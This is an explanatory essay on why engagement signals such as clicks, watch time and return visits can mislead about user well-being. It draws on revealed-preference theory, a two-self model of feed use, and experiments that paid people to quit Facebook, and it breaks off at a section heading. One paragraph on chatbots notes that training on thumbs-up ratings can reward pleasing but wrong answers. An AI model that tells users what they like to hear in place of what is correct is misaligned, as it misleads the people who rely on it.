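# Revealed-preference proxies in AI systems: when engagement misleads about user well-being

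## Revealed preference, and how AI systems read it from behaviour

A revealed preference is a preference that an observer infers from what a person chooses or does. On this view, a shopper who chooses coffee over tea reveals that she prefers coffee, without anyone having to ask her. Economists developed the idea in the 1930s to study consumers. Software companies now apply it on a far larger scale. The operator of a video site, for example, counts an hour of watching as evidence of what the viewer wants and shows her more of the same.

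The programs that do the selecting are called recommender systems. Paul Resnick and Hal Varian coined the term in 1997, according to a blog note from 4TU, a federation of Dutch technical universities. They meant systems that help people find things by using other users' evaluations. These can be explicit, such as star ratings, or implicit, such as clicks, which someone has to interpret. Varian, an economist, has also surveyed the literature on revealed preference.

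Companies record engagement, meaning clicks, likes, replies, time spent and return visits, and use it as a proxy, a measurable substitute for what one cares about. If that is well-being, or how well a person's life goes for her, it matters a great deal when engagement tracks it and when it does not. The obvious alternative is to ask people what they want. A stated preference is what a person reports when asked, and an ideal preference is what she says she would ideally want, as opposed to what she feels drawn to now. A person can open celebrity gossip every evening, call it entertaining in a survey, and say she would ideally like less of it in her feed.

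### From choices to preferences

Earlier economists explained what people bought by the pleasure they expected from it, which nobody could measure. In 1938, Paul Samuelson proposed to "start anew" and define preference by choice, without any reference to mental states (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, *Preferences*, 2006).

Suppose a shopper can afford either a basket with cheese or a basket with fruit, and buys the cheese. An economist infers that she prefers the cheese basket. If next week she can again afford both and buys the fruit, no single strict ranking fits both purchases, and she has broken the weak axiom of revealed preference. To state the axiom formally, let C(A) be whatever she picks from a set of options A. If X and Y are both in A and both in B, and X is in C(A) while Y is in C(B), then X must also be in C(B). Someone who obeys this rule across every possible set of options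 behaves as if she were consulting a fixed ranking, which an economist can work out from her choices without knowing the reasons behind it.

Sensible people break the rule. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes Erna, a dinner guest who politely declines the last apple in a basket but would have taken it if there had also been an orange. She does not want the orange, but its presence changes what taking the apple would mean. Philosophers who hold that preferences are states of mind also object that actions depend on beliefs as well as preferences. A reader clicks on a headline because of what she expects to find behind it. If there is nothing there, her click shows what she expected but reveals very little about her taste.

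### From "she chose it" to "it is good for her"

Samuelson's theory describes what people choose, and concluding that a choice makes the buyer better off requires a further premise. Fumagalli (2025), in *A Defence of Informed Preference Satisfaction Theories of Welfare*, cites one such premise from the philosopher Daniel Hausman and the economist Michael McPherson: preferences reliably indicate what is good for people who are trying to benefit themselves and are good judges of how to do it.

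Amartya Sen challenged the "trying to benefit themselves" part in *Rational Fools* (1977) by distinguishing sympathy from commitment. A woman who helps a stranger because his suffering upsets her acts from sympathy, and she feels better when he does. If she helps because she thinks it is right, and expects to end up worse off, she acts from commitment. Under what Sen called definitional egoism, her interest is whatever she chooses, so even that sacrifice counts as a gain. He wanted a richer account of preference that included metarankings, in which a person ranks her own possible rankings and can wish that she acted on a different one. Someone who wishes she watched less is in a similar position.

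*How are preferences revealed?* (Beshears, Choi and colleagues, 2008) distinguishes revealed preferences, the tastes that would explain someone's observed actions, from normative preferences, which represent the person's actual interests. Five factors make a gap between the two more likely: passive choice, complexity, limited personal experience, marketing by third parties, and choices whose costs and benefits fall at different times. The paper's evidence came from savings and investment, so applying the list to apps is an extrapolation. It is a reasonable one, because autoplay involves passive choice, and choosing between tonight's video and tomorrow's sleep involves costs and benefits at different times.

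Inferring benefit from choice therefore requires that the person choosing has adequate information, real alternatives, enough self-control and reasonably stable preferences. Lazar, Thorburn and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models, and LLM-Based Agents ...*, define considered preferences as the choices people would make with adequate information, a richer set of options and sufficient self-control, and revealed preferences as what they choose among the options they happen to notice. In their example, many users deplore online outrage but engage with it anyway, perhaps because they underestimate how much it harms them over time, have no better option or act on impulse.

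Stability is the condition that a recommender can itself undermine. In *A New Theory of Value for Post-AGI Economics*, Ruan (2026) argues that AI systems change the setting in which people choose while responding to their choices, so a system may become very good at satisfying wants it helped to create. The argument is conceptual, and Ruan does not measure how often this happens. If it does happen, collecting more behavioural data will not help, because the system will have influenced that data too.

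### What a person's interests might be

If a man watches short videos until one in the morning, whether the evening went well for him depends on what makes something good for a person. Philosophers give three main kinds of answer to that question.

On one view, his interests are his considered preferences. If, thinking it over calmly on Sunday, he would have traded the last hour for sleep, then the evening was against his interests even if he enjoyed it. But it is hard to find out what he would have preferred. Critics such as the economist Robert Sugden doubt that he has an "inner rational agent" with a consistent set of answers. Fumagalli replies that the theory needs no such agent, because one can state how informed and how consistent a preference must be to count, and both come in degrees. He reserves "ideal preferences" for a more demanding standard, what a person with complete information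 and unlimited cognitive abilities would want. Researchers who study feeds usually use the phrase for something much less demanding, an answer to a survey question.

On a rival view, well-being consists of felt experiences such as pleasure, happiness and satisfaction. An evening was good for someone, on this view, if they enjoyed it and felt fine the next day. The standard objection is that people can feel content while badly deprived.

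Others hold that certain goods, such as health and friendship, make a person's life better regardless of what they feel or prefer. On this view, the lost sleep in itself counts against the evening. But someone other than the man then has to decide which goods count and how much, so the view is open to the charge of paternalism.

Empirical research splits along the same lines. Experimenters who pay people to stay off Facebook ask them how happy they feel. Researchers on sedentary behaviour measure sitting and health. Designers who ask users what kind of feed they would like are trying to learn something closer to their considered preferences. A result about happiness, health or considered preferences is weak evidence about the other two. Many studies of feeds measure hostility towards political opponents, and treating that as a measure of any of the three requires further argument.

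Designers of recommenders have mostly left the question open. In *Like It or Not*, Khosrowi and Beck (2026) write that researchers usually justify these systems by claiming that they estimate what users prefer and recommend items that are good for them. This is a claim about welfare, measured by preference satisfaction. Khosrowi and Beck find it defective, arguing that the field has no coherent account of how preference, choice and welfare relate, and that it relies on economic theories contradicted by decades of behavioural research and philosophy.

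The complaint applies to anyone who treats a click log as a record of welfare, but it does not rule out basing judgements of welfare on preferences. Fumagalli defends doing so with informed preferences. He concedes that the critics cast doubt on using whatever people happen to prefer at the moment, which is mostly what logs record. He also discusses a cautious test from the economists Douglas Bernheim and Antonio Rangel, under which one option beats another only if the person never picks the other when both are available. If her choice changes with some feature of the setting that has no bearing on her welfare, the test cannot rank the options unless an observer can show that she made a mistake. For example, a viewer might watch the next episode when it starts by itself but stop when she has to press a button. By this test, her behaviour does not show whether she is better off watching or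 stopping.

### How a feed turns behaviour into a score

On large platforms, Lazar and colleagues explain, a cheap filter first fetches some candidate posts, a heavier model then scores each of them, and a last pass adjusts the order, for instance to add variety. The score is usually a weighted sum of predicted engagement, predicted survey answers and the outputs of classifiers that enforce the platform's policies. With engagement alone, it might look like this:

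score = w₁ × P(like) + w₂ × P(reply) + w₃ × P(long watch)

A model estimates each probability P from the past behaviour of this user and others, and the company sets each number w. The example below uses invented figures for two candidate posts for the top of one user's feed.

| Post | P(like) | P(reply) | P(long watch) | Score with weights 1, 1, 1 | Score with weights 1, 5, 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
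| Bicycle repair video | 0.20 | 0.02 | 0.30 | 0.52 | 0.60 |
| Quarrel about a local election | 0.05 | 0.15 | 0.20 | 0.40 | 1.00 |

With equal weights, the repair video ranks first. If a reply is worth five likes, the quarrel ranks first by a wide margin; the order switches once the weight on replies passes about 1.9. The user's behaviour and the predictions stay the same, and only the company's opinion of how much a reply is worth changes. Her behaviour cannot settle that question, because P(reply) covers both thank-yous and furious corrections.

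*Building Human Values into Recommender Systems* (2022) treats ranking items from many users' behaviour as a problem in social choice, the theory of how to combine many people's preferences into one decision. A system that pools upvotes and watch time from many users to rank items for someone else is in effect counting votes. Voting theory does not settle which behaviours should count as votes, so the designer has to decide. Pooling can also mislead because similar behaviour does not imply similar welfare. *Towards welfare-oriented recommendations in activity-travel behavior* (2026) gives the example of two people who visit the same places but may feel very differently about the journey. It proposes that when a suggestion may well leave the user worse off, the recommender should make a safer one or none at all.

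Feeds also violate the economic assumption that options are set independently of the person choosing. PrefGraph, a software package for revealed-preference analysis, can analyse an online shop's click records. It treats the items a customer views in one session as the menu and the item she buys as her choice, and a session ends after a 30-minute gap. The documentation warns that the shop's algorithm selected what she saw. Her choices may look inconsistent only because the algorithm showed her different items on different days.

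### Chatbots and agents

Chatbot developers can also infer users' preferences from ratings and return visits. They may use many thumbs-up ratings to train a reward model, whose scores for the chatbot's outputs guide its further training. Or they may run an A/B test, randomly assigning users to different versions, and keep the version that brings more people back within the week. Either way, they assume that what the user liked also helped her. But she often can't easily judge whether an answer is correct, since she asked because she didn't know, and she may give a pleasing but wrong answer the same thumbs-up as a correct one. Return visits are also ambiguous, because someone whose problem is solved may have no reason to come back.

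An AI agent, a system that takes actions for a user such as buying or booking, must estimate what the user wants before it acts. In *Toward Personalized LLM-Powered Agents*, Xu, Chen and colleagues (2026) write the agent's rule for choosing as π(a | s, h, p), the probability of an action a given the state of the environment s, the agent's internal state h, and a representation p of the user's preferences. The agent builds p from records that predate the task, which can include purchase history, files and past choices, and from signals during the task. Some of these signals are explicit, such as corrections and ratings, and others are implicit, such as patterns of behaviour and the timing of replies. If a traveller's history holds three cheap flights with long layovers, the agent may infer that she prefers to save money, when in fact she was on a student budget at the time. A bad suggestion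 in a feed wastes a moment of her time, but an agent that acts on past choices can spend her money on the mistake, and the fourth cheap flight then enters her history as further evidence of the same preference.

### Why a good proxy can fail once someone optimises it

In 1975 the British economist Charles Goodhart observed that in monetary policy, a statistical regularity tends to collapse once the authorities use it for control. This became known as Goodhart's law, and most people now know the shorter version, that a measure stops being a good measure when it becomes a target.

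Part of the effect is statistical. Suppose a post's watch-time score equals its usefulness plus unrelated noise. Both are normally distributed with a mean of zero, and usefulness has a variance of 1 and the noise a variance of 0.25. The score then correlates with usefulness at about 0.89, which makes it a strong proxy. The expected usefulness of a post with score w is w × 1/(1 + 0.25), or 0.8w. Posts at the top of the ranking are there partly by luck, and their usefulness is on average a fifth lower than their score. Selection alone does no harm in this simple case, because those posts still have the highest expected usefulness of any available.

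Harm comes when somebody can raise the proxy, such as watch time, without raising the target, such as usefulness. Suppose a video-maker has ten hours to spend. An hour on substance adds one unit of usefulness and one minute of watch time, while an hour on the hook, the teasing opening that keeps people from leaving, adds two minutes of watch time and no usefulness. When she makes videos for her own reasons, she spends eight hours on substance and two on the hook, which gives 8 units of usefulness and 12 minutes of watch time. If the platform starts to rank by watch time and she then cares only about that, she spends all ten hours on the hook. Usefulness falls to zero, but the platform's logs show a large improvement because watch time rises to 20 minutes.

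The problem didn't show up in the old data because the people in those data had no reason to make the two quantities diverge. A program that learns by trial and error what holds attention can produce the same result without anyone intending it. But the result depends on the made-up figure of two minutes. If an hour spent on substance had added three minutes of watching, ranking by watch time would have pushed the video-maker towards better videos. How far engagement misleads therefore has to be measured for each system, since it can't be worked out from Goodhart's law.

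### What behaviour has going for it

Asking people what they want also has problems. Explicit signals are often highly informative but typically sparse, as Xu and colleagues note, which limits their use for training, whereas behavioural data accumulates constantly. Behaviour also takes money or time, as a purchase or an evening's viewing does, while ticking "documentaries" in a questionnaire takes almost no effort. Clicks are the exception, since fake accounts can produce them in bulk. People may also distort their answers if they know the answers will shape what the system does. *Building Human Values into Recommender Systems* gives the example of creators, who have an incentive to claim that their work is relevant to as many users as possible. Even people with no motive to mislead misremember how long they spent on their phones and report the tastes they would like to have. Viewing history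 is informative enough that few subscribers to a film service would swap a list based on it for a random one.

Beshears and colleagues list six approaches that use behaviour without equating it with a person's interests: fitting a model that makes the bias explicit, requiring people to choose actively, looking at choices made after long experience, averaging over many people so that individual errors cancel out, giving weight to what people report, and looking at the choices of well-informed people. The appeal to experience is hard to apply to feeds. In a passage quoted in Healthcare Economist's *revealed preferences* (2008), a blog post about the paper, they reason that in most stable settings a person's early choices are likely to be further from her interests than those she makes after many rounds. This is convincing for restaurants, where a diner learns what she likes, but much less so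 for someone who has opened the same app every night for ten years and regretted it most mornings. Two-self models of the user, in which impulses and plans conflict, start from a person like that.

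## A model of a user who stays longer than they want

*The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2022) presents a mathematical model of a company that cares only about its users' happiness. The company still goes wrong because it sees what users do but has to guess what they want. The model leaves out the usual explanation for why people regret the time they spend on an app, which is that the company sells advertising and so has a reason to keep them scrolling.

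They compare the company to a party host who sees that a guest has nearly emptied a bowl of crisps, concludes that the guest loves crisps, and refills the bowl. The guest may love them, or may be hoping that somebody will move the bowl out of reach. If the bowl had held salad, refilling it would probably have been safe.

### Two selves in one feed

The user in the model scrolls through a feed one item at a time, and two selves share control of her. An impulsive self reacts only to the item on the screen. A forward-looking self cares how the whole evening goes, and only her gains and losses count as the user's utility. Four quantities describe the situation:

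- v, the value: what an average item is worth to the forward-looking self while she is still interested.
- W, the outside option: what she would get from spending the same time on something else.
- q, the span: the chance, after each item, that she still wants more. Otherwise she has had enough, and further items are worth nothing to her.
- p, the "moreishness": the chance that an item grips the impulsive self, in which case she goes straight to the next one without considering whether to leave.

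The forward-looking self also decides whether to open the app. She expects to stay longer than she wants, so she opens it only if the visit still seems worth it on balance.

A visit has two phases. In the first, the user is still interested and watches an expected N items. After one item, she is still interested with probability q, in which case she expects to watch N more, so N = 1 + qN, which gives N = 1/(1 − q). Each item leaves her better off by v − W than she would have been elsewhere, so the phase is worth (v − W)/(1 − q) on average.

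The second phase starts when she has had enough. She would like to leave, but she can do so only when an item fails to grip the impulsive self. Call the expected number of extra items M. With probability p she watches one more and then faces the same odds again, so M = p(1 + M), which gives M = p/(1 − p). These items bring her nothing, and each costs her W. Adding the two phases gives:

expected session length = 1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p)

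expected utility = (v − W)/(1 − q) − pW/(1 − p)

Session length is the time the user wanted to spend plus the time she was stuck. Her utility is what she gained from the wanted time minus what she lost from the stuck time. If her utility would be negative, she stays away, and session length and utility are both zero.

The table sets W = 1 and v = 1.5.

| Feed | q | p | Expected items per visit | Expected utility |
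|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 0.9 | 0 | 10 | 5 |
| Somewhat moreish | 0.9 | 0.5 | 11 | 4 |
| Very moreish | 0.9 | 0.8 | 14 | 1 |
| At the limit | 0.9 | 5/6 | 15 | 0 |
| Better content | 13/14 | 0 | 14 | 7 |

Suppose the company tries increasingly moreish feeds. The average session grows from 10 items to 15, and each step looks like an improvement. But once p passes 5/6, the user quits altogether. Kleinberg and colleagues connect this to people, often among the heaviest users, who announce that they are deleting their accounts.

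In the last row, the company has found content that keeps users interested for longer. Sessions average 14 items, the same as on the very moreish feed, but the user gets 7 units of utility instead of 1. A company cannot tell from average session length which of these two feeds it has built.

These two feeds have the same average session length but different spreads, so more detailed logs would distinguish them. Such logs would not distinguish two feeds whose values of p and q are swapped. A session's length is the sum of two waiting times, and the log records only the total, so the swap leaves the whole distribution unchanged. With v = 3, a feed with q = 0.9 and p = 0.8 gives an average of 14 items and a utility of 16, while the feed with those values swapped gives a utility of only 1.

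The model is deliberately simple. Items are interchangeable draws from one pool, and the user's habits never change. A variant in which her interest fades steadily, instead of ending at a random moment, produces similar behaviour. She also forecasts correctly, so the model excludes people who open the app even though doing so leaves them worse off on average. The harm it describes is that the user benefits less than she would from a better feed. Field studies have documented self-control problems on social media, but the paper is theoretical and does not estimate p, q or v for any real platform.

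### When more engagement helps

Engineers can set p, q and v only indirectly, by choosing features they can observe, such as topic or format. Each choice produces some combination of the three, and Kleinberg and colleagues call the set of available combinations the content manifold. On a salad-like manifold, the choices differ mainly in quality, and the feed with the longest sessions is also the best one for the user. On a manifold where only p varies, every gain in engagement makes the user worse off.

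Most real choices probably fall in between, because gripping items are often more enjoyable too. Suppose value rises with moreishness, so that v = 1.5 + 0.4p, with q = 0.9 and W = 1 as before. Increasing p from 0 to 0.5 lengthens the average visit from 10 items to 11 and raises utility from 5 to 6. Beyond that, visits keep getting longer but utility falls. At p = 0.75 the user watches 13 items and her utility is back to 5. At p of about 0.9 she watches between 18 and 19 items for no net gain. A company that maximises session length will settle there, because she would leave the platform if p were any higher.

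A feed can hold a user longer and serve her less well even without appealing to impulse. Kleinberg and colleagues prove that when the most engaging feed is worse for the user than the best available one, it must either be more moreish or combine a longer span with a lower value. They illustrate the second possibility with a long series of instructional videos where one short video would have done. A feed with v = 1.2, q = 0.95 and no moreishness holds the user for 20 items and gives her 4 units, compared with 10 items and 5 units at the starting point in the table.

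They also prove a result in favour of engagement. Suppose p never exceeds a small number a, and v always lies within b of a typical value v₀. Then the user's loss from a feed chosen for engagement is at most 2bT + a(v₀ + b)/(1 − a), where T is the expected session length on the feed that is best for her. With a = 0.05, b = 0.01, v₀ = 1.5 and T = 10, she loses less than 0.3 out of roughly 5. Companies that optimise for engagement are therefore assuming that nothing they offer is very moreish and that everything is about equally valuable. That may be nearly true of a library of lectures, but it is much harder to believe of a feed that mixes family news with celebrity gossip.

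A company could test the bet by changing the design. If it introduces autoplay and viewing of gossip videos rises far more than viewing of science videos, the gossip is probably more moreish. Break reminders make a feed less moreish. The model treats a break as an item with low moreishness, low value and high span, and mixing breaks into a feed averages their parameters with those of the other items. Suppose one item in ten is a break with p = 0, v = 0 and q = 1. On the very moreish feed in the table, utility rises from 1 to about 1.3. On the starting feed, where the user could already leave whenever she liked, it falls from 5 to about 3.9. These figures assume a break takes as long as an ordinary item, which exaggerates the utility lost to breaks, but they show why the same reminder can help people on one app and only annoy them on another.

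Other signals come from outside the session. If visits grow longer while fewer people open the app, moreishness is a likely cause, which is one reason to use methods that estimate value from return visits. Surveys also help, but their results can be misread. On the very moreish feed, the paper's formula implies that visits that happen to last 10 items leave the user at about −0.3 on average, while visits of 30 items leave her at about +4.4, because a very long visit usually means that her interest lasted. An analyst who sees this might recommend longer sessions, but lengthening them by raising p would make her worse off.

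The number of suggestions on the screen also matters. If each thumbnail has a 20% chance of triggering the impulsive self, the chance that at least one does is 67% with five thumbnails and 89% with ten. More suggestions also give the forward-looking self better options, so the best number is somewhere in the middle. Experiments that reward engagement will tend to favor too many suggestions, but they can also favor too few, because a user who fears getting sucked in may become pickier about staying.

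### What behaviour cannot settle by itself

The tests with autoplay and breaks rely on an assumption that isn't in the logs: that the forward-looking self is back in control after a break. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, show that some such assumption is unavoidable. They study inverse reinforcement learning, in which a program infers people's goals from their behaviour. Programmers usually assume that people choose well apart from random slips, but people's errors are often systematic. So they ask what the program can infer without any assumption about how rational the person is.

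A person can be modelled as a reward function, which scores every action in every situation according to what she wants, and a planner, which turns those wants into behaviour and contains all her skills and biases. Even with a complete description of what she would do in every situation, a program could fit any reward function to her behaviour by choosing a suitable planner, because a planner can produce that behaviour whatever the rewards are.

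A viewer lets the next episode play every night. She may be acting on a wish to watch it, she may have no preferences and be acting out of habit, or she may hate every minute and have a planner that reliably picks the worst option. All three explanations predict the same behaviour on every future night, so more data will never show which is right. If an assistant acts on a guess, then whatever it does, some reward function compatible with her behaviour makes its shortfall at least half as large as the worst possible.

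Armstrong and Mindermann find that preferring the simplest explanation makes matters worse. They measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces the explanation. "She wants whatever she does" takes very little code, and so does the account in which she always picks what she likes least. A realistic account takes a great deal of code because it has to include human biases in detail, such as why irrelevant numbers seem to sway people's valuations of chocolate more than of wine. Reversing both the wants and the planner adds almost nothing to the length, so simplicity is no help in distinguishing a person's wishes from their exact opposite. The results about short explanations assume a reasonable programming language. The claim that the realistic account is long is a conjecture, which they support with qualitative arguments.

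People use beliefs about what humans tend to want, and what counts as roughly rational, to rule out the idea that viewers plan their evenings in order to be miserable. Armstrong and Mindermann call these beliefs normative assumptions. People often agree about each other's motives because they share these assumptions. The assumptions help less in closer cases, such as whether a fifth episode was a lapse or a pleasure, and most of the cases a company faces when it optimises a feed are of this kind.

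Kleinberg, Ludwig and colleagues (2023) argue in *The Inversion Problem* that algorithms often predict something other than what their designers hope to learn. A recommender predicts clicks, but its designers hope to identify preferences. A program that automates a radiologist's work predicts the diagnoses that radiologists make in the moment, when they may be tired, but its designers hope for the judgements radiologists would make on reflection. Predicting behaviour more accurately does not close this gap, so designers have to work backwards from the behaviour to the state of mind that produced it, which the paper calls "inversion".

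*The Inversion Problem* gives the example of a smart pantry that restocks a kitchen based on what the household eats. The manufacturer sells the pantry like any other appliance and has no advertisers to please. If the household keeps finishing biscuits it would rather not have in the house, a pantry that perfectly predicts what will be eaten will keep buying them. Morewedge, Mullainathan and colleagues (2023) draw the same lesson in *Human bias in algorithm design*, arguing that modern algorithms are accurate enough but that their design leaves out psychology.

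But the normative assumption has to come from psychology too. In the feed model, Kleinberg and colleagues explicitly assume that the forward-looking self's preferences are the user's actual preferences and that the impulses are obstacles to them.

### Whose preferences are the real ones?

Behavioural economists have made similar assumptions for years, and Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden (2016) argue in *Preference purification and the inner rational agent* that economists have not justified them. Preference purification means working out what a person would have chosen with adequate information and without lapses of attention, reasoning or self-control, then using that choice to measure her welfare. According to Infante and colleagues, this treats a person as a perfectly rational agent inside a faulty psychological shell, and economists study the shell in detail while assuming without argument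 that the agent exists.

Infante and colleagues take their main example from the legal scholar Cass Sunstein and the economist Richard Thaler, who popularised "nudging", or steering people's choices by changing how options are presented. Customers in a cafeteria tend to take whatever is displayed most prominently. Joe, for example, takes cake or fruit depending on which is in front. Sunstein and Thaler want the manager to arrange the counter so that customers are better off "as judged by themselves". To examine what Joe's own judgement would be, Infante and colleagues imagine SuperReasoner, who shares Joe's tastes but has unlimited intelligence, information and self-control. He knows exactly how the cake would affect his health and how much he would enjoy it. If logic doesn't determine how to weigh one against the other, he may, without making any error, take whichever is in front, as Joe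 does.

Experiments give this some support. Students who had received a coffee mug wanted a median of $7.12 to part with it, while students choosing between a mug and money valued it at $3.12. The gap looks irrational, but it does not show which figure is wrong. In another study, workers picked a free snack to be delivered a week later. They chose unhealthy snacks more often in the late afternoon, when most were probably hungrier. That result is awkward for the two-self model, because the forward-looking self is supposed to make choices a week ahead, yet those choices varied with the time of day.

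They argue that psychology's distinction between a fast, automatic system and a slow, reflective one does not justify the assumption. The slow system evolved later and may mainly assist the fast one, and nothing guarantees that it could produce consistent preferences by itself. But they accept that someone who pays more than necessary for identical electricity has made a mistake, and that two-self models are perhaps reasonable for a drug user who repeatedly tries and fails to quit. A person who has deleted the same app four times resembles that drug user, while someone who sometimes wishes she had read a book instead is much closer to Joe.

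The dispute also raises a charge of paternalism. A parent who limits a two-year-old's chocolate knows that she is overruling the child's genuine wish. Infante and colleagues observe that calling an adult's choice a mistake makes the same kind of intervention look like help. They leave open whether governments should ever intervene in this way. With feeds, the worry is that a company that slows the feed for the sake of a user's "actual" preferences has decided which of her wishes count. This worry is hard to use as an argument for leaving feeds alone, because someone has to order the posts in any case, and ranking by engagement favours her impulses.

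Daniel Hausman defended a modest form of purification. Suppose Joe cares about his health and deeply regrets his occasional sugar binges. Hausman argued that anyone can see health matters more to Joe than sweets, without assuming an inner agent. *'On the Econ within'* (Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden, 2016), a reply to Hausman, adds detail to the story. Joe regrets the cake when he is not hungry and is looking at his waistline in the mirror, but in the cafeteria, short of cash because he left his money at home, he would regret having to settle for fruit. He values health, small pleasures, resolve and spontaneity, and he weighs them differently in different places. Asking him which preference is really his doesn't help, since his answer may also depend on where he is.

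This objection is serious for anyone who treats a user's regret the next morning as decisive, but it is weaker if she expresses the same regret at night while still using her phone.

Beck (2023), in *The Econ within or the Econ above*, gives a more detailed version of Fumagalli's reply that informed preferences require no inner agent. Beck defines purified preferences as those a person would have if her attitudes were coherent and otherwise as close as possible to what they are now. If she intends to stay healthy, believes that this requires choosing fruit, knows that the choice is hers and still intends to take the cake, her attitudes clash, and one can see this without locating a rational agent in her head. Beck also treats purified preferences only as fallible evidence about her welfare. The weak point, which he acknowledges, is that several equally small changes may make a person's attitudes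 coherent. For example, a viewer who intends to sleep by eleven but keeps watching could become coherent either by switching off the screen or by giving up the bedtime.

Sugden would drop the search for true preferences. Collins, in *Robert Sugden's The Community of Advantage*, a review of Sugden's book, describes its aim as replacing utilitarianism in economics with contractarianism, which judges arrangements by what people could agree to. For a feed, this suggests giving users controls they can set and spending less effort guessing what they would want on reflection. Somebody still has to choose the default settings, which many users never change.

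The user's utility depends on how much the pleasure she takes in unwanted items counts. On the very moreish feed, she watches four items after she has had enough, and each lowers her utility by 1 unit before any pleasure is counted. If her pleasure in each of those items counts for g units, her utility is 5 − 4(1 − g). Kleinberg and colleagues assume that g = 0, which makes her utility 1. At g = 1, the extra items do her no harm. At g = 1.5, each is worth as much as an item she wanted, and her utility is 7, the same as on the better feed. She watches 14 items in every case, so the company cannot learn g from the length of her visits.

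## What happens when people are paid to leave Facebook

A company cannot tell from its logs whether a user would have been better off without a visit. An experimenter can get closer to an answer by paying some people to stay away and comparing their feelings with everyone else's. Allcott, Braghieri and colleagues did this with US Facebook users in the four weeks before the 2018 midterm election (*The Welfare Effects of Social Media*, 2020).

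Researchers recruited 2,743 people through Facebook ads and asked each one the smallest payment they would accept to deactivate their account for four weeks, an amount economists call willingness to accept. The median was $100. About three-fifths of the sample would leave for less than $102, and the researchers randomly chose which of these people to pay to do so. Because the choice was random, later differences between the paid and unpaid groups are probably effects of being off Facebook.

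Leaving Facebook freed about an hour a day for the average participant. People spent less time online overall, and more time watching television alone and seeing family and friends. By contrast, when Kalra (2025), in *Hate in the Time of Algorithms*, replaced the ranked feed of an Indian video app with random posts, time on the app fell by 35% and the most affected users switched to other apps.

The people who left Facebook also knew less about the news by the end, and their views on policy were less polarised. Their affective polarisation, the gap between how warmly people feel towards their own political side and towards the other, did not fall by enough to rule out chance. Their scores on an index of well-being, based on questions about topics including happiness, life satisfaction, anxiety and depression, rose by 0.09 standard deviations (SD). If scores follow a bell curve, that is enough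 to move someone from the 50th percentile to about the 54th. After the payments ended, they continued to use Facebook much less than the comparison group.

A second trial, before the 2020 presidential election, covered both Facebook and Instagram and had about 35,000 participants. *Digital addiction*, a policy brief by Allcott, Gentzkow and Song (2026), reports that staying off either platform for an additional five weeks improved a related index of well-being by about 0.05 SD, a smaller gain than in the first trial. The brief estimates that a gain of 0.09 SD is roughly 25 to 40% of what psychological interventions such as self-help therapy and group training achieve. The second trial's political results, published in 2024, showed effects close to zero on both affective polarisation and polarisation over policy. They are a better guide on polarisation than the first trial's results because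 the second trial was so much larger.

### A high price for a slightly worse mood

Someone who wants $100 to give up Facebook for a month apparently gets at least $100 worth of benefit from it, but people who gave it up reported feeling slightly better. So the price and the reported mood probably aren't both good measures of how well Facebook serves its users.

The two results disagree partly because they describe different people. The median price covers everyone in the sample, but the mood result covers only those who would leave for less than $102. A woman who runs her shop through a Facebook page would probably have asked for more, and she might well have been miserable without it. This doesn't fully explain the disagreement, because someone who accepted $60 still wanted to be paid for a month off Facebook, even though that month made people in her group feel a little better on average.

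Someone paid to leave Facebook for a month may have mispredicted what the month would be like. The experiment by Allcott and colleagues supports this to some extent, because people who had been off Facebook afterwards valued it less than people who had stayed. They conclude that traditional methods may overstate how much consumers gain from the platform. Many users had years of experience with Facebook but little recent experience of life without it, and they needed both to set a sensible price.

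Habit is another possible explanation. A person may want money because she expects to keep reaching for her phone for the first few evenings, even if she thinks she will be fine by the second week. A weakened habit would also explain why people who had left used Facebook less once they could return.

Another possibility is that the price people put on leaving Facebook is right and the mood scale is incomplete. Questions about happiness and anxiety don't measure whether someone heard about her cousin's new baby or knew who was running for Congress. The people who left did know less about the news. That loss counts if considered preferences are what matter, even if it never affected anyone's mood, but it may not count if only feelings matter.

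The mood results may also be biased, because participants knew whether they had left Facebook. Many must have read that social media is bad for them, and some may have reported feeling better because they thought they should. The effects were 0.05 to 0.09 SD, so even a modest bias would matter. The small average gain is therefore weaker evidence that Facebook does harm than its statistical precision suggests. It is better evidence against the claim that Facebook makes the typical user much happier over a month.

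### Measuring self-control

In *Digital Addiction*, Allcott, Gentzkow and Song (2021) tested the habit explanation more directly. They define addiction as habit formation, where using something today makes a person want more of it tomorrow, combined with a self-control problem, where she uses more than she would have chosen in advance. A habit need not be bad, since someone who practises the piano every day may come to enjoy playing more. It does harm when it turns a lapse of self-control today into more use next week.

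The experiment ran from March to July 2020 with about 2,000 American adults. Participants installed Phone Dashboard, an Android app that checked every five seconds which app was on the screen, so the researchers did not have to rely on people's memories of their usage. The researchers tracked Facebook, Instagram, Twitter, Snapchat, YouTube and web browsers. Their recruitment ads did not mention phone use or social media, as doing so might have attracted people who were already worried about it.

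A quarter of the participants could earn $50 for each hour they cut from their average daily use over three weeks, up to $150. That is about $2.50 per hour saved. If they still used the apps less after the payments stopped, that would be evidence of habit formation.

Separately, the experiment let 60% of participants set a daily time limit for each app. Changes took effect the next day, so someone in the middle of a video could not raise the limit to keep watching. When time ran out, some users could extend it immediately, others had to wait two, five or 20 minutes, and others could not extend it at all. Nobody was paid to set a limit. People who always stop when they mean to have little reason to want one, so using the limits is a sign that someone expects to stay on an app longer than planned.

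The bonus cut use by 56 minutes a day, or 39%, while it was in force. The bonus group still used the apps 19 minutes a day less than the others over the next three weeks, and 12 minutes less over the three weeks after that. The limits cut use by 22 minutes a day, or 16%, over 12 weeks. Of the participants who could set limits, 78% set ones that restricted their use and were still using them in the final weeks. On average, participants were willing to give up $4.20 to keep the function for three more weeks.

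Participants also chose between the bonus and a fixed payment equal to what they expected to earn from it. About 24% valued the bonus more because it would push them to use their phones less. A standard model of consumer choice does not easily explain why people would prefer a conditional payment to an unconditional one of the same expected amount.

People knew about their self-control problems but slightly underestimated them. Participants who received neither treatment used the apps for about six minutes a day more than they predicted, even though the researchers had just told them their recent average and paid them for accurate predictions. The bonus group correctly predicted that its lower use would last, but hardly acted on this knowledge. Its members knew three weeks ahead that the bonus was coming, and cutting back early would have made the paid weeks easier. Yet they cut back early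 by only about 12% as much as the researchers' model predicts for someone who takes her habits fully into account.

### How 22 minutes becomes 48

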